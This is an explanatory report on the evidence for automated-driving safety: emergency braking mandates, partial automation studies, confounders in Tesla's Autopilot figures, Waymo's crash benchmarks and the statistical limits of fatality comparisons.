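Waymo puts rear-end crashes at about a quarter of all crashes, so halving them with emergency braking would prevent roughly one crash in eight. Emergency braking does much less for people outside cars. PARTS found that cars able to brake for pedestrians had only 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists.

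Almost every new American car now has emergency braking. CollisionWeek's *Automakers Complete Automatic Braking Pledge as NHTSA Proposes Delaying Federal Mandate* (2026) reports that all 20 carmakers in a voluntary 2016 pledge have met its final target. The far stricter federal standard requires cars to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light, the same conditions in which the BlueCruise cars failed to brake.

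Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that carmakers might be unable to certify some cars in time, which would make them illegal to sell. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that safety campaigners call the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The industry had already challenged the standard in court, but that case has been on hold since February 2025.

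NHTSA originally estimated that FMVSS 127 would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. If so, two model years without the standard could lead to about 720 more deaths over the lifetime of those cars, or fewer if carmakers improve their systems anyway. The standard also carries a risk of false alarms, on which NHTSA has asked for data.

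### Partial automation beyond emergency braking

Cars with partial automation usually have emergency braking too, so either could explain a low crash rate. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing cars that have both with similar cars that have only crash avoidance features. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurance claims, studied BMW and Nissan vehicles in 2021, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) later studied them too. According to Automotive Fleet, partial automation brought no further safety benefit.

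IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" in CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI Research Sees Little Benefit from Partial Automation in Preventing Crashes* (2024). The description is fair for these cars, but the studies could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. If drivers use the system for 10% of their distance and it prevents 30% of crashes over that distance, their total falls by only 3%. The cars had also been on the road for several years, so the findings may not apply to systems that can drive through a city.

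Tesla publishes much more favourable figures. In its safety report for the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles in Teslas driven with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. It put the American average at one per 702,000 miles.

Comparing Teslas driven with and without Autopilot keeps the make of car and the definition of a crash the same, but the share of miles driven on motorways may differ. Suppose there are 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, whether Autopilot is on or not. If drivers cover 90% of their Autopilot miles on motorways, the rate with Autopilot is 0.65 crashes per million miles. If they cover only 30% of their miles without Autopilot on motorways, the rate without it is 1.55. Driving with Autopilot would then seem 2.4 times as safe, even though Autopilot has no effect on crashes in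 this example.

Tesla's ratio is 6.4, which road type alone would not explain in this example. But drivers also choose when to use Autopilot, and they may switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction. If they crash more than five seconds later, Tesla does not count the crash against Autopilot.

The comparison with the American average has further problems. Teslas are newer than the average car, and their owners may drive differently from other drivers. Tesla also counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint such as a seat-belt tensioner, while the average comes from police reports, which include many milder crashes. The choice of which crashes to count can change the rate considerably. In the human benchmarks that Waymo uses, the same population of drivers has 1.06 crashes per million miles in which an airbag deploys in their own vehicle, but 3.77 in which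 anybody is injured.

Even a perfect comparison would measure the car and its driver together, so it would reveal little about how either would do alone.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's cars have no driver to correct them, so their crash rate is a better guide to what the automation can do. Potter cites the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes. Both figures come from Waymo's safety page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The page gives each difference as a percentage and as a number of crashes, and the totals in the table are calculated from these.

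| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Waymo's staff built the benchmark from police reports and estimates of the distance people drive in the same counties. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city. They also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers involves two crashed vehicles, so counting crashes would make people look almost twice as safe.

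People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate, assuming that 32% of crashes with any injury go unreported. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the benchmark, rather than 82%.

The figure for serious crashes is less certain because it is based on three crashes. By chance, a fleet with the same underlying risk might have had anything from one to nine. If we treat the benchmark as exact, this puts the true reduction between about 85% and 99%. The results for single cities are even less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

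Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes over 170.7 million miles through December 2025 in an older version of its page, and 94% fewer through March (Waymo, 2026). The count of serious crashes appears to have stayed at three while the cars drove another 100 million miles. That is encouraging, but Waymo counts a serious crash only once a police report confirms the injury, so a single late report would lower the latest figure from 95% to 93%.

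### Who has checked the comparison

Waymo staff developed the method in papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, including comparisons covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Outside reviewers examined those papers before publication, but the latest percentages come from Waymo's own updates. Waymo publishes its mileage, crash lists and benchmark counts, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. American law requires the company to report these crashes, so leaving any out would be risky.

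A study of insurance claims by the reinsurance company Swiss Re provides a partial check. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared only with drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, it still had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference. The study does not depend on police reports, but it is not fully independent because Swiss Re collaborated with Waymo.

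The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* also looks at the federal data. It reports that Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but that its crash rate per million miles is falling. This supports the trend but does not test the comparison with human drivers.

The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers. That is the right comparison for judging whether replacing today's driving would reduce crashes, but not for a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober drivers alone because nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive.

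Crash rates per mile also make robotaxis look somewhat safer than they are, because the cars drive empty between passengers. If 40% of the distance were empty, a 6-mile ride would take 10 miles of driving, and the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 70% per passenger mile, compared with 82% per mile driven.

### The model driver in Santa Monica

For a single collision, Waymo can compare its car with a simulated human driver instead of an average. In the Santa Monica collision, the child stepped out from behind a tall SUV during morning drop-off at the school. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit the child. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

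Waymo's research uses a model driver who is sober and already looking at the conflict. Such a model needs a starting speed, a rule for when a person could recognise the danger, a response time, and a curve for how hard the person then brakes. The accuracy of the comparison depends on these choices. Real people often do worse than the model because they are looking elsewhere.

The difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from braking slightly sooner. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², a car slows from 17 to 6 mph in 3.2 m, and from 17 to 14 mph in 1.2 m. The Waymo car therefore braked over about 2 m more, which at 17 mph corresponds to braking a quarter of a second sooner. An automated car could plausibly brake that much sooner.

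The assumption about speed is more open to dispute. A careful parent outside a school might have approached more slowly. If the model driver takes one second to start braking, the child would have been 8.8 m away when first visible, and a person driving at 12 mph with the same response time would have stopped 1.6 m short. The model's estimate that Waymo's car reacted faster than an attentive human at 17 mph may be correct, even if a more cautious human would not have hit the child. NHTSA's investigation could help establish whether 17 mph was appropriate there.

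### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo does not publish a rate for fatal crashes and says it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so at most three of its crashes can have been fatal under its definitions.

The United States averaged about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. The rate on city streets may differ, but we can assume that human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule used earlier for Honda's Level 3 cars, a fleet would then need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash before we could be 95% confident that it does better. Each fatal crash raises the required mileage, even if another driver caused it.

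| Fatal crashes in the fleet's record | Miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 470 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 780 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be slightly too few to prove that its cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers, even with no fatal crashes. The distance needed depends mostly on how much safer the cars are. For an even chance of proving any advantage, they need about 900 million miles if their true rate is half the human one, and about 6.4 billion if it is only a fifth lower. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 900 million in about three more years and 6.4 billion in about thirty.

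By then the software will have changed many times, so the early miles will come from versions no longer in use. Waymo combines all software versions in its results because separating them would make the estimates even less certain.

Simulation provides quicker but weaker evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids many mistakes that kill people, but reconstructions of past human crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only automated cars make.

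### What the rates leave out about dense traffic

None of these comparisons separates dense traffic from light traffic. Waymo divides its results by city, severity and type of crash, but the human mileage in its benchmark is an annual average for each place, so Waymo cannot compare its cars with human drivers at rush hour. That comparison would require the number of miles both groups drive at each traffic density.

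Waymo's crash types give indirect evidence of how its cars perform in dense traffic. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected of human drivers. Their advantage was smaller in front-to-rear crashes, which are typical of queues and matter most in dense traffic. They had 88 of these, 48% fewer than the expected 169. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so many of the 88 may be cases in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car. Good braking does not prevent those crashes, and a car that stops unexpectedly can cause them.

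The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Its cars seem to handle San Francisco almost as well as Phoenix, even though people crash far more often there. But the cities differ in many ways besides traffic, such as hills and the number of pedestrians.

Waymo's page covers only surface streets, so it leaves out fast, dense traffic. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. Even if the page included freeways, it would not count the closed-lane incidents of November, because nobody was hurt. Crash rates leave out every conflict that somebody else resolved in time. Counting those conflicts, as the Swedish observers did at junctions, would produce usable numbers much sooner than waiting for crashes.

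Waymo's crash record also reflects human help, because remote agents were available to the cars throughout the miles it calls driverless. The company says this help is part of how it has expanded safely. Without figures on how often the agents' advice prevents or causes a crash, nobody outside the company can estimate what the crash rate would be if the cars had no remote agents.
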